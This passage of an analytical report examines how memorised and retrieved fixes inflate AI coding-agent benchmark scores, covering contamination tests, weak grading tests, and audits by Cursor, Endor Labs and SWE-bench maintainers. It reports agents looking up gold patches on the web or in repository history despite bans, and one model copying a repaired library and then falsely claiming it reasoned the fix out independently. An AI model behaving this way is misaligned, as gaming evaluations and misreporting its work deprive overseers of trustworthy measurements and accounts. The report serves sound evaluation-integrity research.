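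For the difference to be significant, GPT-4o would therefore have needed to patch 13 of the 15 older vulnerabilities (87%), compared with 40% of the newer ones. Even if memory raised the true success rate from 40% to 60%, a serious distortion, a test of this size would find a significant difference only about one time in ten. SEC-bench's result is compatible with anything from no contamination to a great deal of it.

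#### Which date to use

A vulnerability has several dates. Many receive an identifier in CVE, a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Someone can reserve the identifier before publishing any details, and the developers may publish the fix before or after the catalogue entry appears. Lee and colleagues divided their cases by reservation date, while CyberGym uses the disclosure date. *JavaVulBench* (2026) uses the CVE record's publication date and expects users to report a score for the newer cases as well as an overall score.

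For a remembered fix, the most useful date is when the fix became public. Suppose a model's training data ends in June. If the developers published a fix in May but the CVE record appeared in August, splitting cases by the record's publication date would put this one after the cutoff, although the model may have seen the fix. Splitting by the date a researcher reserved the CVE identifier can cause the opposite error. A case with an identifier reserved in May would fall before the cutoff even if the developers published the fix in August, too late for the model to have seen it. Both errors make the groups before and after the cutoff more alike and can hide a real effect.

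The cutoff is often approximate. Where a developer had not published one, Wu and colleagues assumed it was three months before the model's release.

#### CyberGym's larger comparison

Wang and colleagues used many more cases to compare four models' success rates in writing a proof of concept for vulnerabilities disclosed before and after each model's cutoff.

| Model | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff | p-value (Fisher's exact test) |
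|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 169 of 1,419 (11.9%) | 11 of 88 (12.5%) | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1 | 133 of 1,365 (9.7%) | 8 of 142 (5.6%) | 0.13 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 108 of 1,394 (7.7%) | 9 of 113 (8.0%) | 0.86 |
| o4-mini | 33 of 1,365 (2.4%) | 4 of 142 (2.8%) | 0.77 |

Three of the four models did slightly better on the newer vulnerabilities, which is reasonable evidence against a large effect. GPT-4.1's success rate was about two-fifths lower after the cutoff, but with only eight successes this could be chance. The low success rates also limit what the comparison can detect. Another calculation made for this report, using the two-proportion test that Wang and colleagues applied, shows that Claude's rate after the cutoff would have had to fall to four of 88 (4.5%), less than half its earlier rate, to differ significantly.

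The result is also weak evidence about patching benchmarks, because the task here is to write a PoC, and a remembered patch is only a hint for that. Wang and colleagues make the similar point that the reasoning needed to reproduce a vulnerability is rarely public. The comparison is hard to repeat on the newest models, because CyberGym's latest vulnerability dates from April 2025, which leaves few or no cases after a recent model's cutoff.

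#### Smaller and indirect comparisons

Some papers on repair tools include a much smaller check. In *Well Begun is Half Done* (2026), Ye, Sun and colleagues tested their tool on five Java vulnerabilities that developers had fixed after the release of its model, GPT-4o mini, and concluded that leakage had no significant effect. Their main results come from 40 C and C++ vulnerabilities, so the two sets are hardly comparable. *MultiFixer* (2026) cites ten repaired vulnerabilities from 2022 to 2024 as evidence that its tool, which uses GPT-3.5, does not depend on memory alone. These repairs show that the tools can fix some newer bugs, but measuring the effect of memory requires success rates for bugs fixed before and after the model's training cutoff.

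Wu and colleagues found a way to compare older tasks without collecting new bugs. Their method marks a task as contaminated if the model can complete rare pieces of the project's code, which suggests that the project was in its training data, and if the fix was still in the project's code at the model's cutoff. They applied it to 159 published results on SWE-bench Verified and Multi-SWE-bench. For the ten best results, removing the contaminated tasks lowered the success rate on medium-difficulty tasks by more than 20% of its original value. The reduction shrank from 40% for results from 2023 to 5% for those from 2025.

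The first check found every project in the training data of every closed model, so the second check alone decided which tasks counted as clean. A clean task is one whose fix the developers had removed or rewritten by the cutoff, but the model may still have learned that fix from older copies of the code. Bugs in code that developers keep rewriting may also be harder to fix, even within the same difficulty group, which could explain some of the reduction. Wu and colleagues take the smaller reduction in 2025 as a sign that newer models generalise better. That is plausible, but newer models also solve more of the tasks overall, which leaves less room for a difference.

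*RustMizan* (2026) tested four models on vulnerabilities in Rust programs, before and after rewriting the code in ways that kept the vulnerability. The rewriting changed the models' accuracy in finding the vulnerable lines by less than one percentage point on average. To check that the method could detect memorisation, the researchers trained three open models on the original dataset. Those models' scores rose by 47 to 72 points on the original code and fell by 44 to 77 points after the rewriting. This control makes the first result more convincing, although deliberate training on a small dataset probably leaves a much stronger memory than ordinary training does. The test covered finding vulnerabilities but not repairing them.

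#### Open and closed code

Code that was never public avoids the problem of dates. In *Should We Evaluate LLM Based Security Analysis Approaches on Open Source Systems?* (2025), Dozono, Engesser and colleagues tested five models on 100 vulnerabilities from open-source Java projects and 35 from Teamscale, a commercial program with private source code. They gave the models the files that the developers had changed and asked which methods, or named blocks of code, contained a vulnerability. Precision, the share of reported vulnerabilities that matched the developers' fix, averaged 56% on the open code and 34% on the closed code. The drop was significant for four of the five models.

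Dozono and colleagues also divided the open-source cases by date. All five models had lower precision on vulnerabilities recorded from 2023 onwards, but only GPT-4o and o3-mini had a significant drop on any measure. The researchers call this result inconclusive and suggest that models may have seen the vulnerable code before anyone reported the flaw. A more basic problem is that the split falls at the start of 2023, while the models' stated cutoffs range from October 2023 to October 2024. Only one of the 19 newer cases was recorded in 2024, so most of the supposedly unseen vulnerabilities were public before the models' training data ended.

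The comparison of open and closed code doesn't have this flaw, and it shows a large gap. But all the closed cases come from one program, Teamscale, written by one team, and about 71% of them concern access control, compared with 46% of the open cases. The models did worse on the closed code within that category too, so the mix of vulnerabilities doesn't explain the whole gap. Teamscale's vulnerabilities may be harder to find. Testing the same models on closed code from several other companies would show whether the gap is specific to Teamscale.

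## How tests grade a copied fix

Several audits have found that the tests used to grade patches are too weak, and the usual remedy is to write stricter ones. Stricter tests catch many bad patches but not a copied gold patch, because benchmark builders validate the tests by confirming that the gold patch passes them.

### Patches that only stop the crash

Weak tests mainly let through a different kind of shortcut, in which the agent writes its own patch but treats only the symptom. Shen and colleagues describe one in mruby, which compiles a Ruby program into simpler instructions and runs them on a virtual machine. When a call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler should pack them into an array. Because of a wrong number in one condition, it sometimes left 15 arguments unpacked, and the virtual machine then read memory outside the permitted area. The developers corrected the condition in the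 compiler. The agent instead added a check in the virtual machine at the point of the crash. That stopped the reported crash, but the compiler still produced faulty instructions, so similar calls could still crash and others silently used the wrong arguments.

An agent can easily patch one of the functions named in the sanitizer report and go no further. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol edited a function from the crash's stack trace in 81% of its SEC-bench patches. In 92 tasks, the developers had fixed the bug outside the functions in the trace, but 64% of the agent's patches for those tasks edited functions from the trace and still passed. A fix in a different place can be a good one, so the 64% is not an error rate. But SEC-bench checks only whether the original PoC still causes a crash, and by that standard the agent solved 97.3% of the 300 tasks.

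A developer's test can distinguish some of these patches. Le and colleagues give the example of a bug in PHP's `range()` function, which lists the values between two endpoints. PHP assigns each data type a number, and the faulty code added the endpoints' type numbers to decide whether to treat both as strings. A decimal number (type 5) and an array (type 7) have the same total as two strings (type 6 each), so the code treated the array as a string and crashed.

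The developers replaced the sum with a direct check of the types. A second patch keeps the sum and reports an error if either endpoint is not a string. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. But PHP also allows calls that mix a number with a numeral stored as text, such as 9.9 and "0", and should return a list of numbers for them. The developers' patch does this, while the second patch reports an error. The developers' test makes this exact call, so only their patch passes.

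Le and colleagues measured how often the two results differ by running an agent once on each of their 112 bugs with each of three successive Claude models. The agent had instructions for building and testing each program but no PoC.

| Model | Stops the crash | Passes the existing tests | Passes the developer's test | Crash-stopping patches that fail the developer's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 38 of 87 |
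| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 41 of 95 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 33 of 101 |

Across all three models, the developer's-test rate rose by 16.9 percentage points and the PoC rate by 12.5, so the gap narrowed. Le and colleagues conclude that the developer's-test rate improves much more slowly than the PoC rate, but their figures support this only for the step from Sonnet 4.0 to Sonnet 4.5. They are right, though, that a benchmark using only the PoC would make the problem look almost solved, when a third of Opus 4.7's patches that stopped the crash still failed the developer's test.

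Other stricter checks also lower scores. Shen and colleagues tested patches on variants of the original PoC and on harmless inputs that the program should handle as before. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed the original PoC in 97.2% of their 213 tasks but passed all the checks in only 59.2%. Across 11 agents, testing with the PoC alone overstated success by a factor of 1.83 on average. The factor is probably smaller for an ordinary mix of bugs, because Shen and colleagues chose bugs whose repair lies away from the crash site.

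For general bugs, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified and applied them to 11,041 patches that the original tests had accepted. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of these, or about 20%. The top-ranked agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

### Why the gold patch always passes

None of these checks is likely to reject a copy of the gold patch. Le and colleagues, like SWE-bench's builders, kept only bugs whose gold patch passes the tests. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* confirmed that the reference patch passes all 642 of its tasks. If a new test rejected the gold patch, most builders would assume the test was wrong and remove it. The fixes that agents found on the web for xz and in the repository's history for bluemonday passed both the PoC and the developer's test.

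Stricter tests can raise the share of a score that comes from copying. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks, 15 with copied fixes and 45 with patches it wrote itself. If stricter tests reject nine of its own patches and none of the copies, the score falls to 51. That score is a better count of good patches, but the share from copies rises from 25% to 29%.

Comparing a program's behaviour with that of the repaired version has the same limitation, because a program with a copied fix behaves identically. Shen and colleagues address this separately by altering the code so that the published fix no longer fits.

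Some graders don't run tests. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) scores patches against written criteria, which can expose faults that tests miss. In one Django task, the requested fix was to stop adding a model's default sort fields to the part of a database query that groups results. An agent's patch also stopped adding sort fields that the programmer had requested explicitly, and still passed the tests. It scored 0.083 on the criteria, while the reference patch scored 0.958. But some criteria require the reference patch's method, so a copy would score higher than an equally good patch with a different design.

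Human reviewers who see only the finished patch have a similar difficulty. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers reviewed agents' patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests. This method works well for finding working patches that fall below a project's standards, but not for finding copies, because a copied fix is a change the project's maintainers have already accepted.

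### Tests that reject other good fixes

A strict test can also reject a good patch, because the test was written to check one particular fix and may require details that the bug report leaves open. An agent working from the report has to guess those details, which an agent with the original fix already has.

In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI examined the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found material flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks. The tests for 35.5% of the tasks enforced implementation details that the description didn't specify, and the tests for 18.8% checked for functions that it didn't mention.

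One of the tasks with unstated details is to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, show type information in its diagrams. The tests import a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the report never mentions. A patch that does the same work without a function of that name fails before the tests check anything. An example of the other flaw comes from a SymPy pull request that fixed three separate faults, only one of which is described in the task. Models often fixed that fault correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

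OpenAI chose the audited tasks because models struggled with them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500. The true share is probably higher, because the audit did not cover the other 362.

#### The Django parameter

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One task was to add a way to stop a group of Django web forms from creating new records. The tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned a parameter of that name, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and the model then implemented it. OpenAI traces this to Django's release notes, which list the parameter as new in version 4.1.

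GPT-5.2 wrote the code itself instead of copying a patch, but it passed this task because it remembered a name. A model that wrote equally good code with a different name would have failed. OpenAI concludes that models are more likely to succeed if they have seen the tasks in training. That is plausible, especially since three models reproduced parts of other fixes when OpenAI probed their memory. But OpenAI published GPT-5.2's reasoning for only one of the 31 tasks, so it's unclear how many of the others also depended on memory.

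#### How common unstated details are

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, searched whole benchmarks for this flaw. Two language models read each task's description and tests and rated how far the tests went beyond the description. Aggarwal and Hu flagged a task only if both models found that the tests would reject some reasonable, correct fix. Among tasks that earlier evidence had classified, this method flagged 89% of the faulty ones and 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks.

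In one flagged task, a Django date field crashes when someone enters an enormous year. The tests require the repaired code to return the text "0-0-0", which the bug report never mentions. A patch that returns the submitted values, as Django already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the tests of the flagged tasks and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed them, and 61% passed. Loosened tests also let through some bad patches, so for comparison the researchers made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches passed. The difference is good evidence that many of the flagged tests reject correct work, although some of the 61% are wrong. This result casts doubt on METR's assumption that a maintainer would reject every patch that failed SWE-bench Verified's tests.

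On average, the 30 highest-scoring leaderboard entries solved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. Aggarwal and Hu point out that an agent that passes a flagged task must have guessed the missing detail, inferred it from the repository or remembered it from training. They propose asking models for these details with and without access to the repository, to help separate inference from memory.

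### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI's second audit, published in July 2026, found similar flaws in SWE-bench Pro. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken, and OpenAI had these reviewed in two ways. In one review, agents with access to each repository investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 as broken (27.4% of the public tasks). In the other, five engineers independently reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and no longer recommends it as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified.

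The flaws fall into four groups: tests that are too strict, prompts that omit requirements, prompts that mislead, and tests that check too little. Only the last group makes a task easier for a model working from the prompt.

In one task with a misleading prompt, the model must write a table of contents with exact spacing. The prompt's examples begin with one space, but the hidden tests require two, so a model that follows the instructions fails while a copy of the original fix passes. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a more extreme case in Flipt, a program for switching software features on and off. The developers had mistakenly made the operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of", and corrected it later. According to the post, the benchmark uses the tests from the original change, so a correct solution fails. Code copied from a later release would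 probably fail too, because it contains the correction.

Models appear to pass some of these tasks anyway, judging by OpenAI's figures. The agent-assisted review found that tests check too little in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks. The other flawed tasks, about 23% of the benchmark, should make a good solution fail. A model that solved everything else would score about 77%, but OpenAI reports a best score of 80.3%. If OpenAI's labels are right, the best model passed at least 3% or 4% of all tasks despite these flaws. Some of these passes may be lucky guesses or good inferences from the surrounding code. Copying is another possible explanation, because the benchmark's containers once held later commits.

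### Supplying the missing details

Builders can make a strict test fairer by adding the missing detail to the task description. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) tested this on 68 SWE-bench Pro tasks in which the fix and the tests share a new name. Each model attempted every task once with only the description, once with the names added, and once with full declarations, which also give the location of new files and the way to call each function.

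| Model | Description only | With names | With full declarations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7 of 68 | 15 of 68 | 20 of 68 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 2 of 68 | 7 of 68 | 10 of 68 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38 of 68 | 37 of 68 | 50 of 68 |

The names helped the two weaker models but not GPT-5.6 Luna, which had already solved more than half of the tasks without them. It may have found some names in the description, worked them out from the project's conventions, or remembered the projects. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and with one attempt per task, small differences may be due to chance.

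Adding too much detail brings back solution leakage. Another model read the gold patch and wrote descriptions of how the new code should behave. When DeepSeek was given these descriptions along with the declarations, it solved 49 tasks instead of 20. A language model judge found that the descriptions disclosed parts of the solution, while names and function signatures disclosed none.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* requires a task's instructions to state any behaviour that the hidden tests check, without explaining how the reference patch achieves it. Its builders found that unstated requirements were the main fault in 141 tasks. They repaired 119 of these, mostly by adding a short statement such as an exact value or function signature. They discarded the other 22 because the tests depended on the particular way the developers had written their patch, and stating that would have given away the solution.

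For each repaired instruction, an engineer who had not seen the original task or the reference patch wrote a solution from the new text alone. The builders kept the repair only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This check shows that someone can pass the task without having the reference patch, which running that patch cannot show.

### Memory and the developer's-test gap

Le and colleagues acknowledge that models may have seen some of the 112 bugs in training, but argue that memory can't be the main reason for the results. If models mostly succeeded by recalling the developers' fixes exactly, the models' patches should also pass the developers' tests, and many don't.

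An exact copy of the developers' patch passes the developers' test. Sonnet 4.0 produced 87 patches that stopped the crash, but 38 of them failed this test, so at most 49 (56%) could be exact copies. For Opus 4.7, the limit is 68 of 101 (67%).

The patches that pass both tests, which a stricter benchmark would count as successes, could all be derived, all be memorized, or be a mixture. The rise from Sonnet 4.0 to Opus 4.7 doesn't show which, because a newer model may reason better and may also have been trained on more of the fixes. A model can also memorize a fix incompletely. If it has memorized which function to change but not an exception that the developers allowed for, its patch may stop the crash but fail the developer's test, even though most of the answer came from training data.

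Le and colleagues accept that some developers' tests may be too narrow, and suggest treating the pass rate as a lower bound on the quality of patches. This is reasonable for quality because a good patch can fail a narrow test. But the pass rate is not a lower bound on the ability to derive a fix, because any copied patches count towards it.

Their other argument is that results changed when they altered the instructions or the PoC but kept the model and the bugs the same. This shows that the setup affects scores, but it doesn't rule out the model remembering fixes, because extra context may also help it recall them. A more direct test would compare developer's-test results on bugs fixed before and after each model's knowledge cutoff.

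### When passing runs become training data

Developers also use these tasks to train models. In supervised fine-tuning, they can collect trajectories that passed the tests and train a model to produce similar ones. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the tasks itself, and training makes the behaviour in successful attempts more likely. Both methods usually judge success by the test result, so they treat a copied fix the same as one the model worked out itself.

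Copying can also be over-represented among the successes because it works reliably. Suppose an agent attempts one bug 100 times. In ten attempts it finds the published fix, and all ten pass. In the other 90 it tries to derive a fix, and ten of those pass. Copies are a tenth of the attempts but half of the successes. If the test also requires an unstated name, and only two of the 90 attempts guess it and pass, copies make up ten of the 12 successes. An agent trained with a strict test can therefore learn to copy more strongly than one trained with a lenient test.

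Le and colleagues warn that such runs reinforce copying instead of reasoning about the bug. They infer this from how the training methods work. They did not train a model to measure the effect, so its size is unknown.

Tests can also fail a correct fix. In one run by Le and colleagues, an agent correctly repaired Fiber, a web framework for Go, and rewrote one of the project's tests to cover the repair. The developers had changed the same test file, so the harness couldn't add their test and recorded a failure. Le and colleagues report that such collisions can affect up to about 32% of cases in a full run, and their harness now restores the affected files before grading. Without that step, training would penalise an agent for writing tests, but not one that only pasted in the fix.

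Tests that check too little also affect training. *TestJack* (2026), a method for finding gaps in benchmark tests, notes that agents may recognise an implied requirement and still skip it because they get no credit for behaviour that no test checks. Better tests help with this, but preventing rewards for copying requires checking how the agent found its fix.

*FrogNano* (2026), a project that trained a small coding agent, includes rules for making that check from the trajectory. Retrieving a commit counts as a leak if the commit was made after the buggy version, refers to the same issue as the gold patch, and changes the same files. The rules allow the agent to read older commits and to reuse code that was already in the files it was given. *FrogNano* also warns against relying on issue numbers alone, because Django's SWE-bench tasks use pull request numbers while its commit messages often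 cite numbers from a separate tracker. This kind of review can remove runs in which the agent looked up the fix, but not runs in which it remembered one.

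## Measuring how much of a score comes from copying

Passing tests don't show whether an agent copied its patch, so evaluators need other evidence to tell how much of a score comes from copying. They can compare the agent's patches with the gold patches, check its trajectories for lookups, or rerun the benchmark in a sealed harness and see how far the score falls.

| Method | Copies it can detect | Copies it misses | What it can mistake for copying |
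|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the gold patch | Word-for-word copies from any source, including memory | Copies with small changes | Short fixes that most programmers would write the same way |
| Reading trajectories | Lookups on the web, in the history or in leftover files | Remembered fixes, unless the patch contains telltale details | Lookups that had no influence on the patch |
| Sealed rerun | Passes that depended on access to the fix | Remembered fixes, and copied fixes that the agent could also have derived | Passes that depended on legitimate use of the web or history |

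### Patches identical to the developers' fix

In November 2025, a maintainer of SWE-bench compared the patches that research groups and companies had submitted to its leaderboards with the gold patches. The maintainer wanted to know whether models were repeating the developers' pull requests and whether any submission looked suspicious.

Patch files include details such as line positions, so two patches with the same code can still differ as text. The maintainer's script therefore compares hunks, which are blocks of changed lines and a few unchanged lines around them. It removes added comment lines and ignores any file that the gold patch doesn't touch. A submitted patch counts as a match only if it contains every hunk of the gold patch word for word.

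| Benchmark | Average share of exact matches | Range across submissions |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 6.7% (about 34 of 500) | 0–13% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 4% (12 of 300) | 0–11.2% |
| SWE-bench, full | 2.45% (about 56 of 2,294) | 0–4.05% |

The figures for SWE-bench Verified leave out one outlier, a 2024 submission called Honeycomb, which matched the gold patch on 78.7% of the tasks. This was far more than the share of tasks it had solved, even though a real copy of a gold patch would pass the task's tests. The maintainer found that the uploaded file held 2,236 patches for the full benchmark instead of 500 for SWE-bench Verified. The leaderboard had graded only the intended 500, of which 16 (3.2%) matched. The rest of the file probably contained gold patches that someone had included by mistake.

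The averages are percentages of all tasks, including those the agents failed. If an agent solved half of SWE-bench Verified and had matches on 6.7% of the tasks, those matches would make up about 13% of its successes.

Some of these matches arise without copying. The Django username fix changed one closing symbol in each of two lines, and a model that understands the bug has few other ways to write the repair. The maintainer had no comparison group of bugs the models could not have seen, so it is unclear how many matches to expect without copying.

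An agent can copy a fix and escape an exact-match check by renaming a variable or adding a line beside the repair. Such a check would probably have missed at least the 17 runs in Rajendhran's audit that relied on a retrieved solution without directly copying it.

SWE-bench's maintainers plan to check every new submission and ask for an explanation if more than 20% of its patches match the gold patches. This should catch another submission full of gold patches, but not moderate copying. An agent that would normally match on 6.7% of the tasks could copy the fixes for another 13% and stay below the threshold.

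Looser measures of similarity can also miss copying. *AgenticRepair* divided the number of changed lines that two patches share by the number of distinct changed lines across both. Only two of its 298 patches scored above 0.70, although the patches often changed the same files as the developers' fixes. But extra edits lower the score. A patch that changed 32 lines, the median for the tool's successful patches, would score only 5/32, or 0.16, even if it contained a complete five-line gold patch. SWE-bench's script would still detect that copy as long as the extra edits were in separate hunks.

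### Lookups in the trajectories

For Cursor's study, Jain built an agent to audit 731 trajectories of Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting on SWE-bench Pro. The auditor received each task description and trajectory, but not the test result, and judged whether Claude had retrieved the known fix. It flagged 63% of the successful runs. In 57% of all runs, Claude found the merged pull request or the repaired source file on the web and reproduced the fix almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from later commits in the repository.

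The first percentage is a share of successful runs, and the other two are shares of all runs. If the audited runs are the ones behind the model's score of 87.1%, about 637 of them passed, and about 401 of those had retrieved the fix. About 417 runs reproduced a fix from the web, so at least a few of those runs must have failed the tests. The agent may have copied those fixes incompletely, or from a later version of the file that developers had changed after the fix.

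Hiding the test result prevents the auditor from treating a pass as a sign of copying. CAISI instead showed the result to its reviewer models because they had trouble telling from a trajectory whether the run had succeeded. It also gave them the reference solution, which made them much better at recognising unintended solutions. Several models review each trajectory and rate their confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reports a detection only if the average is at least 5.

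Jain reports neither a human check like CAISI's nor an error rate for the Cursor auditor. The auditor's count of web lookups should be fairly reliable, because a trajectory records which pages an agent opened. It is harder to judge whether the agent needed what it found, especially if it had already worked out most of the repair.

Hamin and Edelman found successful lookups in only 0.1% of SWE-bench Verified runs. The difference from Cursor's 63% is too large to be explained by auditing methods alone, but it doesn't measure how quickly the behaviour has spread, because the models, tasks and harnesses were all different. The wording of the prompt also matters, as Jain saw more attempts to find the fix when it told the model to work without stopping.

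DataCurve, which promotes its own benchmark DeepSWE as an alternative, also audited SWE-bench Pro. VentureBeat reports that DataCurve found Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had each read the answer from the repository's history in more than 12% of the runs it reviewed. AI Engineer's summary of the DataCurve talk gives higher rates for attempts: 25% for Opus 4.6 and 18% for Opus 4.7, compared with about 1% for Gemini models and none for GPT models. CAISI also found that attempts were much more common than successes, so an audit should state which of the two it counts.

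These rates don't apply to a whole family of models. In Rajendhran's audit, GPT-5.6 models accounted for 16 of the 49 runs that retrieved the solution, although DataCurve had found no such attempts by GPT models. Rajendhran's audit tested newer models and used a different harness.

Auditors can also count only the copying they recognise. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) manually reviews the transcripts behind its published capability evaluations. It reports that, to the best of its knowledge, no model cheated without being caught, but warns that more capable models may try harder to hide what they do.

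### Endor Labs' audit of a security benchmark

The company Endor Labs runs the Agent Security League, a leaderboard that uses tasks from the SusVibes benchmark. Each patch receives one score for whether the code works and another for whether it is secure. The instructions forbid agents to search the repository's history or the web for the fix, or to recover an existing fix in any other way.

Compagna (2026), in *Recall, not reasoning*, reports 182 confirmed violations:

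| Where the fix came from | Cases |
|---|---|
| The model's training | 137 |
| The repository's history or the web | 39 |
| A repaired copy in the agent's workspace | 6 |

The leaderboard's counts for individual combinations of agent and model add up to 202 instead of 182, and Compagna doesn't explain the difference.

To identify remembered fixes, the reviewers looked for details that were in the developers' patch but not in the task. These included comments hundreds of characters long, typos, and the CVE identifiers of vulnerabilities that nobody had mentioned to the agent. In a task from Plone, a system for managing websites, the model reproduced the developers' comments about which file types a browser may display. Such details are much better evidence than similar code, because understanding a bug doesn't tell you how someone else worded a comment about it. SWE-bench's script discards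 this evidence when it removes comments.

The method misses a model that remembers a fix but writes its own comments, or none, so 137 is probably an undercount.

One of the six workspace cases involves Mako, a Python library for generating web pages. Claude Opus 4.8 opened a repaired copy of Mako installed in the project's test environment, then wrote that this copy confirmed a solution the model had "reasoned out independently". Compagna found no earlier draft of the fix in the trajectory, and the patch matched the installed copy character for character, including a comment. An auditor therefore cannot rely on an agent's account of how it found a fix.

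This audit found mostly remembered fixes, whereas Cursor's found mostly web lookups. Part of the reason is that Jain's auditor looked for fixes that the agent had retrieved, so a remembered fix would have counted as derived. The ban on lookups may also have contributed to the difference. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, running in Claude Code, account for 35 of the 39 cases involving the history or the web. Compagna takes the low numbers for newer models as a sign that stricter instructions work, but did not test those models without the instructions.

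After the audit, Opus 4.8's scores in Claude Code fell from 80.7% to 73.7% for working code and from 23.5% to 14.5% for secure code. Compagna corrected the security grading at the same time, so these drops don't measure copying alone. The old method accepted patches that failed up to a certain number of tests. It had accepted a patch for Pillow, an image library, that failed two tests, including the one that checked the vulnerability. Some models' security scores rose after the correction.

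The set of tasks also appears to have changed. The initial scores of the four newly tested combinations are consistent with 166 tasks, while the revised scores are consistent with 179. For example, no whole number of successes out of 179 gives Gemini 3.5 Flash's initial score of 79.5%.

Endor Labs sells software security products, so it benefits from the audit's main message that coding agents still produce insecure code. This interest is less relevant to how the violations divide between memory and lookups.

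### Running the benchmark again in a sealed harness

Jain also ran the models in Cursor's sealed harness and compared the scores with those from the standard one.

| Model | SWE-bench Pro, standard | SWE-bench Pro, sealed | Fall on SWE-bench Pro | Fall on SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 points | 9.1 points |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 points | 7.5 points |
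| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not published | Not published | Under 1 point | Under 1 point |

Two runs of 731 tasks can easily differ by two points by chance. The drops for Opus 4.8 and Composer are much larger than that, but the drop for Opus 4.6 is too small to distinguish from no change.

A sealed harness can lower a score for reasons unrelated to copying, such as by blocking documentation or breaking part of the agent. Le and colleagues found that Claude Code sent every shell command to a smaller model for a safety check. Their system had no connection to that model, so each command waited about two minutes before running. A fault like this in Cursor's harness probably doesn't explain the other models' lower scores, because it should have lowered Opus 4.6's score too. But Opus 4.8 may use the web more for legitimate purposes, and so may have lost more when Jain blocked access.

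The fall in score can also be smaller than the part of the score that came from copying, because the sealed scores still include fixes that the models remembered and any that they found in downloaded packages.

Sealing the harness changed how the models compare. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting led Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in the standard harness but only 6.0 in the sealed one. Composer dropped from ninth to last among the 18 combinations of model and effort setting, and Opus 4.6 rose from 15th to eighth.

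The effort setting seems to matter too. Opus 4.8 lost 8.2 and 9.1 points at its two highest settings, but between 3.8 and 5.2 points at the lower three. An agent that works longer has more chances to search for the fix, although Jain didn't publish lookup rates by setting. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 lost between 1.1 and 3.8 points.

Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. It sells a coding agent and develops Composer, and the article recommends benchmarks built from private code, naming the company's own CursorBench. Doubts about public benchmarks make a private one more attractive. But Composer lost more points on SWE-bench Pro than any other model in the study, which does not help Cursor promote it. Composer also fell from eighth to 16th place in Rajendhran's much smaller rerun, which gives the results limited outside support.

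### The share retrieved and the fall in score

Cursor reports that Opus 4.8 retrieved 63% of its successful fixes but lost only 16% of its score when Jain sealed the harness. Together, the two results show roughly how often the model copied a fix it could have found without help, though Jain doesn't combine them.

In the standard harness, Opus 4.8 solved 87.1% of the tasks. The calculation treats each percent of the tasks as one point:

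- Retrieved fixes: 63% of 87.1 = 54.9 points
- Derived fixes: 87.1 − 54.9 = 32.2 points
- Sealed score: 73.0 points
- Retrieved fixes that the model found again without access: 73.0 − 32.2 = 40.8 points
- Retrieved fixes that it did not find again: 54.9 − 40.8 = 14.1 points

On these figures, Opus 4.8 had retrieved a fix for 401 of the 731 tasks. After Jain took those fixes away, it solved about 298 of the 401 again, or about three-quarters.

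The share retrieved describes how the agent worked in the original run. It is the important figure for training another model on the trajectories, because even an unnecessary lookup gives that model an example of copying. The fall in score estimates how many passes depended on access to the fix. The sealed score is the best starting point for estimating how well the agent handles new bugs. The 32.2 points would be far too low an estimate, because that figure counts every task with a lookup as one the agent couldn't have solved. The filtered score in *SWE-Bench+* has the same fault.

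The calculation assumes that the audit covers the same runs as the 87.1% score and that its labels are right. If the auditor missed some lookups, derived fixes account for fewer than 32.2 points. The calculation also assumes that the model solved every task in the derived group again and solved none that it had failed the first time. But agents succeed and fail on different tasks from run to run. If a tenth of the derived fixes failed the second time, the model would have recovered about 44 of the 54.9 points instead of 40.8. If it had solved new tasks worth three points, it would have recovered 37.8.

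A lower limit needs fewer assumptions. Even if Opus 4.8 solved every task in the sealed harness whose fix it had originally derived (32.2 points) and every task it had originally failed (12.9 points), those tasks would account for only 45.1 points of its sealed score. The other 27.9 points must come from tasks where it had originally retrieved the fix. So if the audit's labels are right, the model solved at least half of those tasks without the lookup, though it may have recalled some of the fixes from memory rather than deriving them.

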